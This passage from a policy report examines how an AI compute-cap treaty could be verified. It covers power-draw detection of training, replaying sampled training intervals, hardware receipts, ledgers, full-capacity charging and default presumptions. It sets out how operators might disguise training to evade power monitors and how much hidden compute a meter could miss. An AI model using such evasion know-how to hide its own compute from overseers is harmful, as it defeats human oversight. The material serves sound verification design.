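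New chips should be easier to track. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML alone supplies the lithography machines needed to make them, and two or three companies dominate memory production. Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to register their existing clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update the register at least every 90 days.

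Past reporting rules were far less demanding. Erben and colleagues note that President Biden's revoked executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP/s. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, a hundred times the size of the example cluster. They add that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU could not build a complete register by itself.

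### Telling training from inference

During large-scale training, the chips calculate at high power, then exchange their results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole data centre. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A meter that takes two readings a second would be enough. Over a full day, the method detected at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise they tried. In small experiments, that disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93 to 267 per cent. The data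 centres were simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

Measurements on real hardware come from much smaller tests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A monitor trained on readings from permitted work flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, usually within about three seconds.

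Older methods learn from examples of training instead. Kimpson cites two other studies from 2026 that identified training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. Detection fell as low as 43 per cent for some disguises that were new to the software, although one study regained most of what it lost by using a second test that looks for each weight update.

A monitor that learns from permitted work depends on someone recording that work correctly first. When the recording left out idle chips, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while chips were idle, so inspectors would notice the mistake. But if the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm during later training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely. The experiment also used a model with only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts a disguise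 to evade the monitor.

These methods suit a narrow definition better than a broad one. Kimpson counts a sample as training only if it contains at least one complete weight update. Chips that generate rollouts or synthetic data are doing inference, so a monitor trained to accept inference would probably accept this work.

Recognising training also leaves open how much of it took place. The energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers it multiplies, and the operator controls all of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the effect on Nvidia A100 chips and worked out how much extra computation a power meter could fail to reveal:

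| What the inspectors have | Hidden work, as a share of declared capacity | The same share of the 1,000-chip month |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings only, theoretical worst case | 116% | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Power readings only, schedule built from measurements | At least 41% | At least 1.05 × 10^24 |
| Power readings, repeated work and the tightest restrictions | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10^23 |

The worst case exceeds 100 per cent because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. If H100s behaved like A100s, a power meter alone could miss an entire training run at the cap. With every restriction in place, it could still miss compute equal to 15 per cent of the cap in a month. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm.

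### Repeating samples of declared work

Inspectors could confirm declared work by repeating some of it. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors would pick intervals at random, rerun the training from the earlier copy, and check that the result matched the later one. They would have to allow for small rounding differences, since chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

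A small sample can be enough. If the developer falsified a share *f* of the intervals and inspectors repeat *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is:

Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the example project's pre-training has 10,000 intervals of 9 × 10^19 FLOP each, and 1 per cent are false. Repeating 300 intervals chosen at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval and take 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 3 per cent of the original work.

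The draft treaty lists repetition among its permitted methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, proposes a six-layer verification system that includes repeating randomly sampled work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating the work in a data centre that both sides trust, which would help protect the developer's secrets. All three are proposals, not reports of a working inspection system.

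Inspectors would also need assurance that the developer had declared everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can later compare it with the declared work. The design is schematic, and the paper does not cover undeclared chips.

Even a perfect match would not show how the developer obtained its data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that issue a verifiable "receipt" for each piece of work, showing what data went in and what came out. It lists as an open problem that compute could enter the project through inputs that are "supposedly training data". Inspectors who repeated all of the example project's pre-training would confirm 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP but would not detect the 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP that the teacher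 used.

### Records made by the chips, and by people

Several proposals would have the chips keep the records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests classifying work by signs such as the number of chips, steady use near their peak rate and communication patterns. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that chips could monitor memory for repeated changes to weights, which it estimates would take up to three years to develop. It warns against relying on number formats, because developers also use 8-bit numbers for large training runs.

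The hardware is not ready to be relied on against a determined government. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that can prove some facts about the work it runs, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that such features still need research before a treaty could rely on them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and said in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since then. Until such mechanisms exist, they would keep inspectors on site.

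Staff can report things that no instrument records, such as an informal agreement to leave a dataset out of the accounts. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblower protection, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. The EU's AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. Testimony can reveal an omission but is a poor way to measure it, since few employees would know how many tokens a teacher model generated.

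### An itemised ledger with audits

An itemised ledger, in which the developer lists each activity and auditors check the entries, is the most precise of three possible designs. Casper and colleagues propose that developers describe each activity and its purpose, justify any estimate or exemption, and show the calculation and the result. Auditors can use a ledger to calculate the total under any of the definitions in the table of totals, and could recalculate it from the same entries if the treaty's definition changed.

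The weakness of Erben and colleagues' method is that auditors start from the developer's own figures. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that even comparing the chip-based and model-based estimates can't expose fraud if both are false. They give a gap of more than tenfold as an example of an implausible difference. That tolerance may be acceptable for a reporting rule, but under a cap a developer could declare 9 × 10^23 FLOP while its chip records allowed for 8 × 10^24, and the roughly ninefold gap would not raise suspicion.

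Auditors can look for evidence outside the ledger. Casper and colleagues point out that the price a developer paid a supplier is easy to audit. If a supplier charged $1 per million tokens, the accounts would show a $1 million payment for the example project's trillion tokens. Erben and colleagues suggest using scaling laws to estimate a model's compute from its test scores. This would work badly for distilled models, whose scores partly reflect compute used for the teacher.

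A ledger also puts the burden of proof on the inspectors, who have to discover any activity a developer leaves out and show that it belonged to the model. The developer has to reveal a good deal about its methods, and Casper and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks.

### Charging all chip time at full capacity

Inspectors could do without most of these records if they counted every chip in a declared facility as training at its peak rate all the time. They would need to know only how many chips of each type the facility held, and for how long. The count would be the same whatever the chips did, so nobody would have to argue about utilisation, rollouts or graders.

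Such a charge would be very high. At the 16-bit rate, 32 H100s would use up the cap in a year, and the cluster of 1,000 would use it up in 12 days, even if it only answered customers' questions. If inspectors could not rule out 8-bit arithmetic, they would have to double the rate, and 16 chips would reach the cap in a year.

Suppose all the example project's work except the teacher's own training took place in declared facilities, and the chips reached 40 per cent of their peak rate when training or grading and 10 per cent when generating text. The full-capacity charge would be about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly four times the operations the chips performed. Text generation would account for 60 per cent of the charge because it uses chips so inefficiently.

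Governments could raise the limit to allow for unused capacity. A limit of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of capacity would allow 10^24 FLOP of actual training at 40 per cent utilisation, but a developer that reached 60 per cent could do 1.5 × 10^24. A cap meant to limit capability would therefore let developers with better engineering train stronger models.

Full-capacity charging works better for clearing sites that could not have broken the cap, because it gives an upper bound on any single job. Suppose a university fine-tunes the example model on 20 H100s for 30 days. At the full 16-bit rate, the chips could add at most 5.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The model started at 9.3 × 10^23, counting only weight updates, so its total could not exceed 9.8 × 10^23. That is under the cap, so inspectors would have no reason to open the logs. If they had to assume the 8-bit rate, the possible total would be 1.03 × 10^24, which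 is over the cap, and the university would need to show some records.

### Presuming that chip time is training

A compromise between these designs would be to presume that chip time was training unless the operator showed otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on the operator is reasonable because the operator has the evidence and decides how much of it to keep. A company could protect its secrets by choosing not to share the evidence and accepting a higher count.

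The draft treaty has a harsher version of this idea. If its technical body decides that the available methods can't provide sufficient assurance about some chips, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep verifying that they stay off. This protects the cap well, but a gap in a hospital's logs could shut down its computing service. Counting the doubtful hours as training would be a more proportionate first step.

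The treaty would have to define what counts as proof that chips were not used for training. Power readings could show that chips were idle. For inference, inspectors could rerun a random sample of the declared requests and accept the declared hours in proportion to the share that matched. In the monthly ledger used earlier for the 1,000 H100s, the operator declared 150,000 chip-hours of inference and could not explain another 10,000. If 200 of 300 sampled requests matched, inspectors would accept 100,000 of the declared hours and count the other 50,000 as training, along with the 10,000 unexplained hours. At the default utilisation of 60 per cent, those 60,000 hours would add 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP to the count.

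Time with missing records has to be counted toward some model's total. If the developer could choose, it would pick a model it no longer needed. The treaty could instead count the time against the developer's yearly budget and provisionally add it to whichever model at the site has the highest total. If that were the example model, its total would rise from 9.3 × 10^23 to 1.06 × 10^24, putting it over the cap because of the missing records. The developer should have a chance to produce other evidence before anyone declares a breach, but it should have to stop training the model in the meantime.

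A sensor alarm alone should not reverse credit the operator has already earned. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. Inspectors could use clusters of alarms to decide which hours to sample.

The presumption also needs a rule about where the output went. Repeating a request can show that a chip generated text, but not whether the developer later trained a model on it. The operator should have to declare what happened to the output before that chip time is excluded from the training count.

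| Design | Charge for the example project | What inspectors need | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised ledger | 9.3 × 10^23 to 1.39 × 10^25, depending on the definition | Logs, code and provenance records | Missing undeclared work |
| Full capacity | 7.5 × 10^24 | Chip inventory and dates | Counting permitted work as training |
| Presumption, complete records | 1.43 × 10^24 | The same records as for a ledger | Missing false declarations about output |
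| Presumption, no records | 4.5 × 10^24 | Chip inventory, dates and a default utilisation | Overcharging an honest operator |

The row for complete records uses the broad count that includes rollouts, grader passes and synthetic data but excludes recomputation and abandoned branches. The row for no records applies 60 per cent utilisation to all the chip time.

### Using the designs together

A treaty could use full-capacity charging to clear small sites, apply the presumption to the rest, and require a full ledger only for models that might be near the cap. Inspectors would then spend most of their time on a few large projects, and most operators would never have to explain their work in detail.

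This arrangement would make a fairly complete definition workable, as long as the default values are higher than an honest developer's figures, so that a missing record raises the count. The default suggested earlier for datasets of unknown origin, which assumes that a 200-billion-parameter teacher generated every token, would be too low in the example project, and the developer could reduce its count by losing the records. The developer kept 250 billion of the trillion tokens, so the default would come to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 4.0 × 10^23 from accurate records.

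The default therefore also has to allow for discarded text. If inspectors assumed that the teacher had generated ten tokens for each one in the dataset, they would count 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP toward the developer's total, and the developer would have good reason to produce the logs. The same default would apply to an honest buyer whose supplier kept no logs, so the treaty should let that buyer use other evidence, such as the supplier's invoices or a sample of the discarded text.
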